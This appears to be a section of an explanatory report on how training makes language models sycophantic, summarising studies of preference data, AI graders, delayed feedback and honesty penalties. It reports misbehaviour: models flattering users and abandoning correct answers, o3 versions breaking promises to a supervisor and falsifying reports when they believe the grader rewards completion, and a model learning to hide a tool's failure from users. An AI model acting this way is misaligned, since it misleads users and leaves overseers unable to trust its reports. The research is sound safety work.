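Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest increases came earlier, when the models learned to imitate example answers. But these models learned from published collections of preferences, so the results may not apply to a model trained on ratings from its own users.

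In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that even before any training as an assistant, every model they tested gave weight to a claim in the question, and more weight if it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Before that training, the models rarely gave up a correct answer after "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", but every trained assistant did so more often. Yang and colleagues found the opposite for challenges, possibly because their challenges included arguments and citations that a model could mistake for evidence.

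People's preferences for agreement also vary. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets in which people compared answers. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 28% of pairs and less agreeable in 20%. In Community Alignment, whose raters come from five countries, the two shares were almost equal. Agreement was often appropriate because the user was right. But when the user made an invalid moral claim, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly disfavoured it.

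This contrast fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that feedback is more biased towards agreement when the person who asked the question also judges the answer. This is always true of users' ratings. But the two collections differ in many other ways, so comparing them is not a proper test of the conjecture.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

A model could also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

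The researchers made two copies of each version of the model and trained them on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that OpenAI's automatic grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while the company's leaders want honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, even though using the tool was the way to complete the task. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

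| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. It also widened on a task that tempted the model to falsify reports. In tests of harmless coding habits, such as the choice of quotation marks, later versions sided more with the grader against users or the company's leaders. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The trend was weak or uncertain on some tasks.

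This study's result suggests that more reinforcement learning can make a model do whatever it believes earns reward. If so, good behaviour in training may not last when the model thinks that nobody is scoring it, or that the grader rewards something else. The grader here was a program that scored code, so the result doesn't show that thumbs-up ratings would have the same effect.

### Other judges, later judgements and separate rewards

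GPT-4o's expert testers sensed a problem that did not show up in the ratings. OpenAI has since said that concerns about behaviour can block a release even when user trials look good, and that it is adding tests for sycophancy. This gives experts the final check, but using their judgments during training is harder. In Meta's experiment with hearts, helpfulness scores fell even though experts' labels were part of the reward.

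AI judges have biases of their own. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with grading instructions that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a model trained with instructions that played these values down. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to have this effect.

Another proposal is to ask for feedback later. In *RLHS* (2025), a person acts on a chatbot's advice, for example by buying a product, and a model simulates whether the product meets their needs. The person, or a language model standing in for them, rates the conversation only afterward. If the simulation is accurate, raising false hopes doesn't improve the chatbot's rating. The study's comparison with immediate feedback relies on these simulated outcomes. Delaying feedback is also not enough by itself, since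 Chai's 30-day retention figures were delayed but measured only whether people came back.

Developers can also reward honesty separately or penalise agreement with false claims. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. In the example above, where endorsing a false belief earned one extra point, the penalty would be one point. They have not tested it in training, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a program chose among several answers. The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The results for o3 also suggest a risk that a model may be honest only while it believes honesty earns reward.

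None of these methods can replace users as a source of information about what they want. An expert can check whether an answer is correct, but may not know what the person was trying to do. OpenAI still considers a thumbs-down useful because it usually means that something went wrong. User feedback was among the signals the company was monitoring when it recognised the problem with GPT-4o. But a model can also learn the wrong behaviour from complaints. In the booking experiment, users gave poor ratings when the model admitted that the tool had failed, so the model learned to hide the failure.
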